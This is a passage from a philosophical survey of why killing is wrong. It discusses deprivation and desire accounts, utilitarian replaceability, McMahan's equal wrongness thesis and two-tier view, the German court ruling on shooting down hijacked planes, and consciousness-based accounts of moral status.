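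Whether Tom would ideally want to preserve his future may depend on whether the imbalance can be corrected. If doctors could correct it, he has a good future available, and Marquis can explain why killing him is wrong without mentioning desires. If nobody can ever correct it, he faces a future in which he values nothing, and a clear-headed adviser who knew this might not want that future for him. Boonin's answer seems to combine a healthy Tom's judgment with a sick Tom's life. Killing the sick Tom may still be wrong, but Tom's ideal desire is a weak explanation of why.

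### What "ideal" adds

A more general worry is that idealising desires makes sense only if something other than desire already determines what is good for us. David Enoch argues this using the example of a watch. We charge its battery so that it shows the correct time, which does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no point in correcting it. Likewise, if our desires determine what is good for us, it is unclear why we should correct them.

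Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that information lets people form desires about what an option would really be like. To find out which ice cream you like best, a careful tester would clean your palate between flavours and make sure you were equally hungry each time. These steps help ensure that you respond to the ice cream rather than to a leftover taste, and they don't assume that one flavour is the right answer.

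Appealing to Tom's ideal desires works if he will recover but is mistaken about what his life will be like. It works less well if he knows exactly what lies ahead, including that he will one day enjoy it, and still doesn't care, because more information won't help him. To say that his desires are defective, we have to say that he *ought* to care, and the obvious reason is that his life is worth having. The value of his future then explains why killing him is wrong. So the appeal to ideal desires depends on that value when "ideal" means healthy or reasonable, but not necessarily when it means well informed.

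DeGrazia finds a similar problem with newborns. An infant wants cuddles, but it also wants hunger and pain to stop, and death would stop them. He doubts that correcting desires like these would always produce a desire to live. Sparrows and turtles also want things that they must be alive to enjoy, so the method seems to give them a right to life equal to ours. Boonin could reply that their futures are less valuable than ours. DeGrazia says that desire would then play no real role, and that early fetuses, which have futures like ours, would also have a right to life.

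That last step is too quick, because Boonin's principle has two conditions, and a sparrow can fail one while an early fetus fails the other. A better question is why the principle should include a condition about desire at all. Flannagan thinks Boonin includes it to get the conclusion he wants. Flannagan notes that a fetus lacks ideal desires only because Boonin defines them as corrections of actual ones. Sobel's informed desires, by contrast, need not start from an actual desire for the thing in question. Someone who has never wanted pineapple may still benefit from eating it, because he would love the taste if he tried it.

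Boonin can say that the pineapple eater already has a point of view that we can inform, whereas an early fetus has none. This is a better reason than Flannagan allows, but it concerns whether the victim has a mind rather than what the victim wants. It also raises a problem about adults because, as Beckwith points out, Boonin accepts that a comatose man whose brain has lost all its contents would not have the same right to life as you or I, even if he would wake up and build a new life.

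## Killing and the total amount of welfare

The deprivation account and the desire theories explain the wrong of killing by what happens to the victim, while utilitarians count what happens to everybody. According to *classical utilitarianism*, an act is right if no alternative open to the agent would have led to a greater balance of pleasure over pain, counting everyone's pleasure and pain equally, and wrong otherwise. People usually attribute this view to the British philosophers Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, though Ebert doubts that any of them held it in exactly this form.

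Classical utilitarians have no special rule against killing. They judge the killing of Clara at 40 by adding up its harms, as they would for any other act. Ebert lists the victim's pain and terror, the pleasure she would have had, the grief of her family and friends, the fear that spreads among strangers, and the killer's remorse and punishment. Fear mattered so much to Bentham that he thought infanticide a far less serious crime than killing an adult, because nobody old enough to hear of it would fear being killed that way. Clara's killer could almost certainly have done something with better results, so on this view he acted wrongly.

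Marquis and the classical utilitarian can agree that Clara loses 40 good years. Marquis thinks killing her is wrong because it takes so much from her, while the utilitarian counts her lost years as part of the total amount of welfare. The Swedish philosopher Tännsjö defends the classical utilitarian view. In *Thou Shalt Sometimes Murder!*, he says that a wrong killing is wrong because it "robs the universe of happiness". He accepts that a larger gain to someone else, or small gains to many people, can make up for the victim's loss.

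### Replacing one life with another

Suppose each good year counts as one unit of welfare, Clara would have lived to 80, and nobody feels grief or fear. If only total welfare counts, a killer could make up for Clara's loss by creating someone new.

| What the killer does | Clara's good years | The new child's good years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spares Clara and has no child | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Kills Clara and has a child who lives to 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
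| Kills Clara and has a child who lives to 80 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Spares Clara and has a child who lives to 80 | 80 | 80 | 160 |

If Clara is killed and replaced with a child who lives to 40, total welfare stays the same, so on the total view she is *replaceable*. Replacing her with a child who lives to 80 is better on this view than sparing her and having no child. On the deprivation account, Clara loses 40 years of life in both cases, and the child's life does not compensate her for them.

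The best outcome is to spare Clara and have the child as well, so a utilitarian normally has no reason to replace anyone. The problem arises only when there is room for just one of them. This is rare among people but normal on farms, where a farmer raises a new pig because the last one has gone to slaughter. The Victorian writer Leslie Stephen defended eating bacon by arguing that without the demand for it there would be hardly any pigs. Tännsjö thinks we may raise animals for food and clothing, although he also thinks that hurting an animal is no better than hurting a human being. Replaceability is one way to reconcile these two beliefs, provided the animals live well and die painlessly.

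Counting average happiness instead of the total does not solve the problem, because killing anyone less happy than average would raise the average. Another option is to count only the welfare of people who will exist whatever we do. The new child's happiness would then not make up for Clara's death, but a child's certain misery would also be no reason against conceiving it.

Tännsjö counts possible people in full and accepts that using contraception may sometimes be worse than murder. He thinks it would be wrong for Adam and Eve to refuse to have children and so prevent many generations of happy people from ever living. One can agree with him about Adam and Eve and still deny that Clara is replaceable. Perhaps we have a reason to create happy people, but not one that cancels what we owe to someone who already exists. Anyone who accepts this must reject the view that only the total amount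 of welfare matters.

### Peter Singer's answer

The philosopher Peter Singer long defended *preference utilitarianism*, the view that we should satisfy as many preferences as possible, giving more weight to stronger ones. Clara wants to go on living and has plans that depend on it. Killing a person, Singer writes, will often "make nonsense of everything that the victim has been trying to do". Tooley had made the capacity for such desires a condition of having a right to life. Singer instead counts the desires themselves as reasons against killing, and he allows other people's preferences to outweigh them.

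The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that this leaves persons as replaceable as before. A new person will have preferences too, and satisfying them could make up for thwarting Clara's. Singer suggested in reply that a preference is like a debt. Thwarting one is bad, but creating one and then satisfying it merely pays off a debt we need not have taken on. This protects Clara, but it implies that creating even the happiest life does no good. As Singer himself saw, it also seems to imply that we should never create anyone, since nearly everyone dies with some wishes unfulfilled.

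Singer's answer does not cover beings with no preferences about their future, such as newborns and many animals. For a time at least, he accepted that they are replaceable. His answer also gives some adults less protection than one would expect. Philosophers usually deny that satisfying a desire is good for a person if the desire depends on a false belief or concerns only other people. Ebert imagines Susan, who has painful terminal cancer and wants to live only because a quack has told her that raw food will cure her, and a man who wants to endure an agonising disease solely so that researchers can learn from him. If we leave out those desires, the victim's own interests no longer count against killing either of them. Yet killing them against their will is plainly wrong.

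### A hermit and a pawnbroker

Suppose a hermit of 60 has 20 good years ahead of him. A passer-by kills him painlessly in his sleep and nobody ever finds out, so the killing causes no pain, fear or grief. A classical utilitarian can still condemn it, because total welfare would have been higher if the passer-by had let him live those 20 years.

The verdict changes if the killing does enough good for others. If the hermit's savings would buy medicine that gives five children ten more good years each, killing him adds 50 good years and loses only 20. In Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, the student Raskolnikov murders a pawnbroker with a similar plan. Tännsjö imagines a version in which Raskolnikov gets away with it and gives himself and the destitute Sonia a good life. He thinks the murder might then have been right, since the pawnbroker was solitary, gloomy and a burden to others.

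A utilitarian could object that Raskolnikov should have stolen the money and left the pawnbroker alive. The philosopher Gilbert Harman designed a case without that option. Five hospital patients will each die unless they receive an organ, and the only suitable donor is a healthy man who has come in for tests. Tännsjö says the doctor ought to kill him if there would be no bad side effects, and that the law should punish the doctor if anyone finds out.

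The deprivation account does not settle this case by itself, since the five patients would lose their futures too. Marquis would have to add that taking a future away is worse than failing to save one. He can add this without giving up any part of his view, whereas a classical utilitarian cannot.

### Rules, motives and strange cases

Utilitarians reply that a test of which acts are right need not be a good method for making decisions. The British philosopher R. M. Hare pointed out that we are not "archangels" with superhuman knowledge and no weaknesses. We know too little and bend our calculations to suit ourselves, so we will do more good over a lifetime if we refuse even to consider killing.

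The philosopher H. J. McCloskey described a sheriff who can prevent a series of lynchings only by framing an innocent man, whom the authorities will then execute. Another philosopher, Timothy Sprigge, answered that a real sheriff could not know this, because the truth might come out or the mob might calm down without an execution. This is a good reason for sheriffs never to frame anyone, but it does not explain why the framing would be wrong if the sheriff's calculation happened to be correct.

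The Australian utilitarian J. J. C. Smart accepted that the killing would then be right, though he was "not happy" about it. He thought it quite possible that no ethical theory could fit all our attitudes. Our moral reactions also developed in a world where secrets leak and plans fail, so they may mislead us about a case where neither can happen. Ebert answers that the principle of utility also owes its appeal to intuition, and that the intuition about the sheriff is at least as strong. The hermit's case is not especially strange either, because murderers sometimes escape detection.

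Other philosophers make rules part of the theory itself. Brad Hooker holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone in each new generation absorbed it. The difficulty of teaching a code counts against it. A code with the single rule "maximise the good" would be very hard to teach, and people would stop trusting one another. The best code would presumably forbid killing the hermit or the hospital's healthy visitor.

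Tännsjö objects that if the best results would come from everyone taking to the streets against a tyrant, the theory requires me to do so even when nobody else will and the result will be terrible. Hooker can probably handle this example, because his code includes a rule that allows people to prevent disasters. Tännsjö and Ebert share a more serious objection, that the theory gives the wrong explanation. It implies that killing the hermit would be wrong because of the results of a code that most people might absorb, which has even less to do with the hermit than the total amount of welfare did.

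### Ebert's three charges

Ebert argues that utilitarians recognise too many reasons to kill. He imagines a Roman emperor who has lions devour a slave to entertain a crowd. Hare had already answered that the emperor should have put on chariot races or football instead. Ebert agrees that this makes the killing wrong on utilitarian grounds, but the crowd's pleasure still counts as a reason for it, which he finds absurd. This reason also gets stronger as the crowd gets larger. Suppose the slave would otherwise have had 30 more good years, or about 263,000 hours. Leaving aside his agony, a crowd of 50,000 could make up for the loss if each spectator's extra enjoyment, compared with football, was worth about five hours of the slave's life.

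The American philosopher Shelly Kagan argued that every good gives us some reason to bring it about. If saving a drowning child required too great a sacrifice to be a duty, he said, the reason to save her would remain but be outweighed. Ebert replies that a standing reason to save lives explains this equally well, without implying that getting somebody a cup of coffee is a reason to kill.

He also objects that utilitarians often condemn a killing for the wrong reason. Suppose that Susan faces a few months of misery that doctors cannot relieve, and still wants to live. Her future contains more pain than pleasure, so on the classical utilitarian view the facts about her favour killing her. That view condemns the killing only because of her family's grief and the public's fear. He argues that killing Susan is wrong because of something about Susan herself. Such patients are also a difficulty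 for Marquis.

Finally, Ebert thinks that utilitarians rank killings wrongly. Other things being equal, they must say that it is worse to kill someone popular, useful or privileged than someone who is none of these, and that a killer who enjoys himself does less wrong than one who feels remorse. He thinks they also rank killing wrongly against other acts. In his example, a tourist beats to death Sameer, a friendless tea vendor who would have lived ten more years at 10 units of happiness a day, or about 36,500 units. Ebert then supposes that Rod Stewart had freely chosen to cancel his 1994 concert in Rio de Janeiro, which 3.5 million people attended. If each of them had lost 2 units, the total loss would have been 7 million units, and utilitarians would have to say that the cancellation was over 190 times worse than the murder.

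A utilitarian can question our reaction to this example, since people are bad at imagining large numbers and we already let millions of people travel to concerts, knowing that a few will probably die on the road. But accepting a small risk to everyone is different from beating one man to death, and it is very hard to believe that cancelling a concert could be more wrong than killing him.

### Tännsjö's comparison

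Tännsjö defends classical utilitarianism by testing it against two rivals. According to the *deontology* he considers, intentionally killing an innocent human being, or in Kant's version an innocent rational being, is always wrong. According to the *moral rights theory*, each of us owns himself or herself, so nobody may kill us without our consent. He applies all three theories to different kinds of killing and asks which best explains the judgments that survive cognitive psychotherapy, his term for trying to find and discard reactions that come from bias or faulty reasoning.

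Tännsjö's main case against the rivals concerns Anna, a terminally ill human rights worker. A former torturer threatens to have all four of her children killed unless she gives her eldest son a lethal injection. She does it, and the other three survive. Tännsjö thinks she did the right thing, though both rivals forbid it. He finds this especially awkward for the rights theory, which is about protecting victims yet forbids violating one right to prevent several similar violations. But Anna's choice is easier to accept than the doctor's, because her son was about to die anyway and the healthy man in the hospital was not, so one can excuse Anna without thinking that only total welfare matters.

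Tännsjö also commissioned surveys in China, Russia and the United States. One question was about a woman whose ex-husband stalks her and who kills him after the police refuse to help.

| | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| She may have done the right thing | 10% | 27% | 44% |
| She should be punished | 86% | 78% | 67% |

At least some of the Americans must have given both answers. Utilitarians can explain how both could be correct. A particular murder may do more good than harm, but nobody would feel safe if the law allowed such murders. Still, people who sympathise with the woman may be thinking of her right to be left alone rather than total happiness. Tännsjö does not treat the surveys as evidence for any theory.

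Tännsjö admits that one case counts against his view. A dying patient faces terrible suffering, understands this fully, and refuses euthanasia on principle. His doctor could kill him painlessly without him noticing or anyone finding out. Classical utilitarianism implies that she should kill him, and Tännsjö shares the intuition that this would be wrong. He adds that counting preferences instead of welfare would not help, because the patient's other desires might outweigh his wish to go on living. The case is nearly the same as Susan's, so a defender and a critic of utilitarianism agree about where it is weakest.

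According to Newey's review, *Taking Life*, Tännsjö gives up this intuition in the published book and declares utilitarianism the winner. Newey objects that Tännsjö has shown it to be better than only two rivals and dismisses others too quickly. One view he dismisses is Ross's, that we have several basic duties, any of which can outweigh another. A follower of Ross could say that Anna did right and that the doctor would do wrong. Tännsjö complains that Ross's principles give no definite answer when they conflict, and leave us to judge each case. That is a real weakness, but utilitarianism gives a definite answer about the dying patient that Tännsjö himself found wrong.

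## Respect for persons and the equal wrongness of killing them

The dying patient who refuses euthanasia would lose little or nothing worth having if his doctor killed him, yet the killing seems gravely wrong. Many people would say it is just as wrong as killing a patient with decades left to live. McMahan calls the general form of this belief the *Equal Wrongness Thesis*, which holds that how wrong it is to kill a person does not depend on how much the victim loses, or on the victim's age, intelligence, temperament, circumstances or popularity.

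McMahan illustrates the idea that killing one person is as wrong as killing another with a version of Raskolnikov who kills people painlessly to give their money to Oxfam. His victims come in contrasting pairs. Young is 20 and Old is 90. Bright has exceptional gifts of mind and feeling, while Dull is slow and stolid. Cheerful sees the bright side of everything, and Melancholy enjoys almost nothing. Fortunate is rich, handsome and healthy, and Unfortunate is none of these. In each pair one victim loses far more than the other, but most people think all eight murders are equally wrong.

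### What the thesis compares

"Wrong" here means hard to justify, and the thesis compares killings only when other things are equal. Several things can still make one killing worse than another:

- whether the killer intended the death or merely foresaw it;
- whether the victim consented, or was guilty of something that made killing him easier to justify;
- how many people the killer killed, and whether they were, for example, his own children;
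- how the death affected other people;
- how much pain the killer inflicted, which McMahan (2008), in *Challenges to Human Equality*, counts as a separate wrong from causing the death.

The thesis covers only persons, so it leaves open how wrong it is to kill an animal. Karhu explains in *Not All Killings Are Equally Wrong* that it also compares single acts. If I kill a young person on Monday and an old one on Tuesday, the two killings are equally wrong according to the thesis. It does not follow that I should be indifferent if I have to choose between them.

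McMahan describes a runaway trolley heading for a station, where it will kill hundreds of people. You can divert it onto a track where it will kill Young or onto another where it will kill Old. Most people think you may divert it, and many would choose Old's track. McMahan suggests that once it is permissible to kill someone, choosing a victim is like choosing whom to save, so the size of each person's loss becomes relevant. Some egalitarians disagree and would toss a coin.

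Karhu calls McMahan a prominent defender of the thesis, but McMahan says that in his 2002 book he neither endorsed nor challenged it, and assumed it for the sake of argument.

### Trouble for theories of loss

Young and Old pose the same problem for Marquis's theory and for utilitarianism as the 25-year-old and the 80-year-old did for Marquis's theory. Measuring the loss by time-relative interests does not help, because both have strong ties to their own futures and Young has much more future to lose.

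A defender of these theories could say that our sense of equal wrongness is an illusion, and McMahan considers three ways of explaining it away. One is that we may be judging the killers rather than the killings. Suppose that one thief steals an object worth $1,000, and another steals something worth $1 that he believes is worth $1,000. Their characters are equally bad, though one did less damage. To test this explanation, McMahan imagines a soldier who enjoys killing Young and another who kills Old reluctantly, to avoid his comrades' ridicule. Old's killer is less wicked and has also done less harm, but McMahan still finds the two killings equally wrong.

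Perhaps both crimes are so terrible that we overlook the difference between them. In the 1970s some commentators said that it made no difference to our judgment of the Khmer Rouge, the Cambodian communist movement, whether it had killed 100,000 people or twenty times as many. McMahan replies that on a theory of loss, killing Old a few weeks before he would have died is not a terrible crime, so the difference should be obvious.

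Finally, someone who could prevent only one of the killings should presumably save Young. McMahan answers that this shows only that Young's death is worse, not that killing him is more wrong. If you could stop either a terrorist's bomb that would kill 50 people or an accidental gas explosion that would kill 50 others and injure a few more, you might reasonably stop the explosion, even though it involves no wrongdoing.

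Someone who explains the wrongness of killing by the victim's loss might instead accept that killing any person is equally wrong, and claim that all deaths are equally bad. The American theologian Paul Ramsey wrote that "all our days and years are of equal worth". McMahan thinks that this confuses two ideas. The *value of a life* is how good it is for the person living it, which plainly varies. The *worth of a person* may be the same for everyone. If the badness of death depended on a person's worth, death could never be good for anybody, even someone whose future held only agony.

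### The hijacked aircraft

German judges have had to decide whether people who are about to die anyway have the same claim not to be killed as everyone else. In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small aircraft, circled over Frankfurt and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He landed peacefully. Two years later, a new law let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if hijackers meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared this power void.

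The court's main objection to the law was that the state would be treating innocent people on such a plane as mere objects in an operation to rescue others. Supporters had argued that the passengers are doomed anyway. The court answered that every person's life and dignity have the same constitutional protection, however long that person has left to live, and that people on the ground could rarely be sure the passengers were doomed. It called the argument that passengers consent to the risk when they board "an entirely preposterous fiction", and said that the argument that they have become part of the weapon denies their humanity.

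The court thought that shooting down a plane carrying only the attackers would not violate human dignity, because holding people responsible for what they have chosen to do treats them as subjects, not objects. It still struck down the whole provision, because the constitution had not given the federal parliament the power to enact it.

Karhu points out that if the Equal Wrongness Thesis is true, the passengers' short life expectancy makes no difference to whether shooting down the plane is permissible. If there are 100 people on board and 3,000 in the hijackers' target, the thesis implies that killing the 100 is as hard to justify as killing any other 100 innocent people, but saving the 3,000 might still justify it.

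The court therefore also had to claim that the state may not kill innocent people to save others. Its argument that the passengers would die "as a means to save others" is doubtful, since shooting down the plane would work just as well if they were not on board. Their deaths look more like a side effect, as in the trolley case. Uncertainty about what is happening on the plane is a better reason for rejecting the law, but it would not apply where the minister knew all the facts.

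### A worth that has no price

The idea that persons have a worth of their own comes from Kant. He thought that things with a price can be replaced by something of equal value, whereas a person has a dignity "exalted above all price". He based this dignity on our ability to reason and to govern ourselves by rules we make.

On this view, Clara's worth is not an amount of benefit to her or anyone else. It is the same whether she has 40 good years ahead or none. Creating another happy person cannot make up for killing her, because no one can replace her. McMahan says that anyone who kills a person against her will treats her with contempt and claims an authority over her life that belongs to her alone.

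Clara does not earn this respect by her achievements, and she could not lose it by doing evil. If killing an attacker is permissible, the reason cannot be that he has become worthless. We also owe respect to Clara herself, not to an amount of worth that she contains. If her worth were what mattered, helping her die would be wrong even if she were in hopeless pain and begged for it, because her death would remove something precious from the world.

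### McMahan's two tiers

McMahan calls the view that the wrongness of killing depends on the victim's worth the *Intrinsic Worth Account*. It explains why killing Young and killing Old are equally wrong, but it works badly for animals. Two dogs with the same mental capacities presumably have the same worth, yet it seems worse to kill a dog in its prime than a decrepit one, apparently because the dog in its prime has more to lose.

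He therefore proposes a *two-tiered account*. Below a certain threshold of mental capacity, the wrongness of killing depends on how much the victim loses, which he measures by its time-relative interest in living. Above the threshold, killing is wrong because it fails to respect the victim's worth, which is equal for everyone. Persons are the beings above the threshold, and newborns are presumably below it. Nozick had suggested a similar division, "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people".

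A person's interests still matter in the upper tier. It is worse to inflict an hour of agony on someone than ten minutes of moderately severe pain. McMahan suggests that the amount of harm becomes irrelevant only when an act leads to the victim's death, the victim is a person, and the act is wrong all things considered. The trolley case does not meet the last condition, so the smaller loss can be a reason to choose Old's track. McMahan admits that he cannot explain why harm should become irrelevant in exactly these circumstances. He drew the conditions from our judgments about cases, so they do not independently support those judgments.

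### Consent to being killed

The account of respect that McMahan finds most suggestive comes from the American philosopher Warren Quinn, who never worked it out in detail. According to Quinn, rights are moral powers to forbid or require certain behaviour by other people. On this view, perhaps the most important reason not to kill someone is that they choose, or would choose if they thought about it, not to be killed.

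This explains the case that Tännsjö found awkward. The dying patient has forbidden his doctor to kill him, and his bleak future does not give the doctor authority to overrule him. It also explains why a patient's request can matter so much, since a doctor who grants it does not override her will. And it offers a reason to accept equal wrongness, because a killer either violates the victim's refusal or does not, and in this respect Old's refusal is no weaker than Young's.

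McMahan objects that consent is not always enough to make killing permissible. His Deluded Pessimist is not depressed, but wants to die because a mistaken philosophy has convinced him that his life is worthless. In fact, his life would be well worth living, and killing him would clearly be wrong. Quinn could explain this by what the pessimist would lose, but then killing him would be less wrong than killing someone who refused consent. If we think the two killings are equally wrong, McMahan concludes, respect for a person must include some concern for that person's good.

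If he is right, the upper tier does not permit killing people simply because they ask to die. The case for permitting it is clearest when a patient freely asks to die and death would not be bad for the patient. The pessimist's request surely counts for something, so it is less clear that killing him is as wrong as killing someone who wants to live. But anyone who thinks the two killings are equally wrong must admit that what the victim stands to lose can matter even in the upper tier.

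### Whether the loss never matters

Some philosophers reject the equal wrongness thesis. Soto (2013) concludes in *Killing, wrongness, and equality* that the permissibility of killing innocent, nonthreatening persons depends on their age. Karhu argues against the thesis by comparing killing people with making them unconscious.

McMahan himself lists several difficulties for the thesis. Breaking someone's leg is worse than breaking a toe because it does more harm, so it seems arbitrary that the amount of harm should not matter when the harm is death. Killing a man who will certainly die of natural causes within a minute, when this would save another innocent person, also does not seem as wrong as killing someone with years to live. The 2002 book adds a case of two poisons, one killing within minutes and the other after ten years. The thesis implies that using either is equally wrong, but many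 people will think that using the slow poison is less bad.

Perhaps killing a person is wrong because of both the disrespect and the loss. McMahan rejects this mixed view because it implies that killing Young is worse than killing Old. A defender could reply that it is worse, but that we overlook the difference because both crimes are terrible. That reply failed as a defence of pure theories of loss, but it is much more plausible here. Suppose, with invented figures, that the disrespect counts as 1,000 units of wrong and each lost year adds one. If Young has 60 years left and Old has one, killing Young comes to 1,060 units and killing Old to 1,001. Young's murder is only about 6% worse, which we could easily fail to notice. On the loss alone, it would be 60 times as bad.

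The mixed view also explains the trolley case without a special condition, because the disrespect is the same on both tracks and the loss breaks the tie. It does not explain the case of the man with a minute to live, whose murder would still come to 1,000. It also gives up strict equality, because an emergency could be just serious enough to justify killing Old but not Young. To that extent, age can matter on the mixed view, as it can on Soto's.

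### Equal worth from unequal capacities

The mental capacities that supposedly give persons their worth also come in degrees, which makes it hard to explain why people with greater capacities don't have greater worth. Kant answered that our rational selves exist outside the world of cause and effect, so differences in natural talent don't affect their worth. McMahan expects most readers today to find this impossible to accept.

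Rawls offers a more modest model, which he calls a *range property*. All points inside a circle are equally inside it, even though some are nearer the centre. Perhaps everyone above the threshold is likewise equally a person.

Competence to make one's own medical decisions may work like this. The philosopher Daniel Wikler argued that once someone is intelligent enough to make a certain kind of decision well, any further intelligence is surplus, so a genius has no stronger right to decide than any other competent person. McMahan replies that we can tell how much competence is enough because its purpose is to reach a rational decision. Since worth has no purpose, he argues, we cannot explain in the same way why extra capacity should stop adding to it.

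Children raise a related problem. Crossing the threshold makes an immense moral difference, but a child's mind develops gradually, with no sudden change to match that difference. It is also hard to say where the threshold lies, because one low enough to include all young children may also include chimpanzees.

McMahan considers letting worth rise with capacity above the threshold. The child's change of status would then be less abrupt, but killing Einstein would be worse than killing most other people, which few of us can accept. He later proposes a three-tier account, in which individuals between two thresholds have an intermediate status. This also makes the child's change of status less abrupt, and it gives some apes more protection, which McMahan welcomes. But it doesn't explain why differences in capacity stop mattering above the upper threshold.

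The philosopher Tim Mulgan called McMahan's attempt to base sharp moral boundaries on continuous properties "an essentially unstable combination", and McMahan agrees. Ebert objects that any such boundary is arbitrary, because evolution has produced creatures whose mental abilities differ by degrees. A theory of loss needs no such boundary, but only because it gives up the idea that killing any person is equally wrong.

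### Disrespect without harm

The comparison between murder and harmless trespass did not explain why killing is so much worse than other forms of disrespect. In McMahan's example, someone tweaks your nose after you have told him not to. He has violated your will just as a killer would, so a theory of respect cannot explain the difference if disrespect consists only in overriding a person's choice. The obvious explanation is again what the victim of a killing loses. McMahan himself says that killing is the greatest possible violation of respect because it inflicts "the ultimate loss".

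Omelianchuk's *The Inviolateness of Life and Equal Protection* presents an opposing case. A Nazi officer shoots a mother on her way to the gas chamber, where she would have died 20 minutes later after watching her two children die. She is too distraught to enjoy her last minutes with them. The officer takes no valuable future from her and perhaps spares her something terrible, but he plainly wrongs her.

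Omelianchuk concludes that we owe respect to the living person, not just to her choices. He quotes the philosopher Chappell, who says the main point about killing is that "the someone is taken away". On this view, unlike a trivial act such as tweaking a nose, the officer's crime is grave because it destroys a person. This explains why killing is so serious without appealing to the good years the victim loses. But it still appeals to something that happens to her. If another 20 minutes of existence has no value for her, we need to know why ending her existence is so much worse than overriding her will in some other way.

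### Killing donors for their organs

Omelianchuk applies his view to the dead donor rule, under which surgeons may take vital organs only from people who have already died. Some bioethicists want to let patients near the end of life choose to donate their organs in an operation that would kill them. Omelianchuk argues that this would threaten political equality, because the law would treat donors' lives as less worthy of protection against killing than recipients' lives.

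Omelianchuk asks who decides whether death would harm the donor. If the patient decides, there is no reason to exclude healthy people. The philosopher John Harris accepts this, and healthy volunteers have reportedly offered their hearts to Stanford's transplant team. If a doctor or official decides, a patient's choice counts only after someone else has judged that her life is no longer worth living. Omelianchuk also cites the philosopher David Velleman's argument that once dying is an option, a terminally ill patient who wants to live may have to justify her choice, which nobody asks a healthy person to do.

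Requiring both consent and a judgment that death would not be bad for the patient is less arbitrary than Omelianchuk suggests. Her consent removes the objection that the surgeon is overriding her will, and the judgment about her future removes the objection that he is depriving her of something good. The Deluded Pessimist shows why consent alone may not be enough. A doctor can judge that a patient has nothing good left to live for without thinking that she matters less than the recipient because, as McMahan's distinction makes clear, he is judging the value of her remaining life and not her worth.

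Velleman's worry is harder to answer. A dying patient who knows that her heart could save someone may feel that she has to explain why she wants to keep it for her last few weeks.

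## The worth of a conscious subject

A newborn has experiences but no plans and no idea of itself, so theories that reserve respect for persons struggle to explain why killing it is a grave wrong. One response is that the victim matters as a conscious subject, whether or not it is a person. On this view, killing Clara at 40 is wrong because it ends her existence, and would be wrong for the same reason if she had only a week to live.

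### A conscious life under way

Marquis discussed a simple version of this idea, which he called the *discontinuation account*. People value the experience of living and want it to continue, so perhaps killing is wrong because it ends that experience. A fetus has no experiences, activities or projects to end, so the account gives no reason against abortion. Marquis admitted that it seems as intelligible as his own account, but tried to show that it adds nothing.

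Marquis's argument starts with a patient who begs to die because nothing else can relieve her severe pain. A bare rule against breaking off experience would forbid killing her, so the account has to mention the value of the experience. Marquis's own account has to do the same, since this patient has a future too. He then varies her recent past, which she may have spent in agony, in a coma or living well. If good years lie ahead of her, killing her is wrong in all three cases. If only agony lies ahead, we want a theory that allows killing her in all three. Her past makes no difference, so Marquis concludes that only the value of her future determines whether killing her is wrong.

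This shows that it doesn't matter how the patient's recent past went. But she has lived a conscious life in every version, so the argument cannot show that the existence of a conscious subject makes no difference. To test that, we would have to compare her with a being that has the same future but has never been conscious. The obvious example is an early fetus, which is the case in dispute.

A critic can therefore stop appealing to the victim's past, as Marquis recommends, and say that killing is wrong chiefly because it ends the victim's present. On this view, a normal fetus's future is one reason to protect the fetus, but Marquis was wrong to treat that future as the only consideration. "The present" is better understood here as the subject, who has one experience after another and keeps the capacity for more while asleep. If it meant only the experience someone is having at this moment,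 killing would take almost nothing, because that experience was about to end anyway.

### Destroying something valuable

Joshua Shepherd suggested something similar in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Consciousness and death's badness*. He started from a problem for McMahan's account of time-relative interests, on which a newborn has about as little stake in its future as a late fetus. He proposed adding a second source of moral importance that depends on the victim's mind as it is now: "To possess a conscious mental life is to be a locus of value." Destroying a great work of art deprives later viewers, but it is also bad simply because a valuable thing no longer exists. Perhaps killing a conscious being is bad in the same way.

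The proposal protects newborns but not fetuses younger than about 26 weeks, which Shepherd thinks are incapable of consciousness. He meant it to supplement the time-relative account, since death can be bad in more than one way. In reply to a reader, Shepherd said he made the comparison with art partly because killing the old seems no less wrong than killing the young. He found this suggestion intuitive but was not sure we should accept it.

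Shepherd's proposal resembles McMahan's respect for persons, except that it requires only consciousness, not higher mental capacities. Elsewhere, in *The Moral Insignificance of Self‐consciousness*, he rejects the claim that a being's self-consciousness gives us strong reasons not to harm or kill it.

The comparison with art avoids one utilitarian problem, because painting a new masterpiece does not make up for burning an old one. But it explains why it is bad that Clara no longer exists, not why her killer has wronged her. Ebert quotes the philosopher Frances Kamm's distinction between saving a bird and saving a painting. We can save a bird for its own sake, because it will get something out of going on living. We may save a painting because of its worth, but not for its own sake. Someone who burns a painting may wrong its owner, or everyone who loves it, but does not wrong the painting.

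### Richer and poorer minds

In *The moral status of conscious subjects*, Shepherd later argued that an experience has value of its own only if it includes some good or bad feeling, such as pleasure, fear or boredom. He agreed with the philosopher Andrew Lee that a world containing a creature whose only experience is of slight brightness seems no better than a world without consciousness. Once an experience includes feeling, its other features add to its value or disvalue. For example, suffering at the sight of a loved one's pain is worse than a similar feeling about a character in a film.

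Minds differ in how rich their experience can be. In *Consciousness and Moral Status* (2018), Shepherd measures richness by how many kinds of experience a subject can have, how much it can combine in a single experience, and how coherent its experiences are over time. He thinks a being's moral status probably rises with richness, but he allows that other things affect status too.

On this account, conscious subjects do not all count equally. Shepherd sees no obvious point at which a being would have "full" moral status, and he thinks we cannot yet say that human beings rank above many other animals. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suggests that spiders may have sophisticated perception and very little feeling, while snails and their relatives may have simpler perception but richer feeling. If so, Shepherd's account favours protecting snails before spiders.

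Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain't All That*, objects that the account may also rank people by the richness of their experience. A composer has a richer experience of a Debussy étude than a small child does. Shepherd had answered in his book that such comparisons will rarely be appropriate, because the child's play may be purer and more intense than anything the composer can now enjoy. Levy replies that people who start with richer experiences may be keener to develop them, so small advantages grow. Levy adds that if we cannot compare the composer with the child, we cannot rank a human being above a mouse either. If richness determined how wrong a killing is, it could be less wrong to murder someone with a dull inner life, which hardly anyone would accept.

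### Ebert's argument for equal worth

Ebert avoids this ranking by giving every conscious subject the same worth. Like McMahan, he thinks that killing is wrong because it fails to respect the victim, and he calls his version the *dignity of subjectivity account*. Slightly simplified, his argument is:

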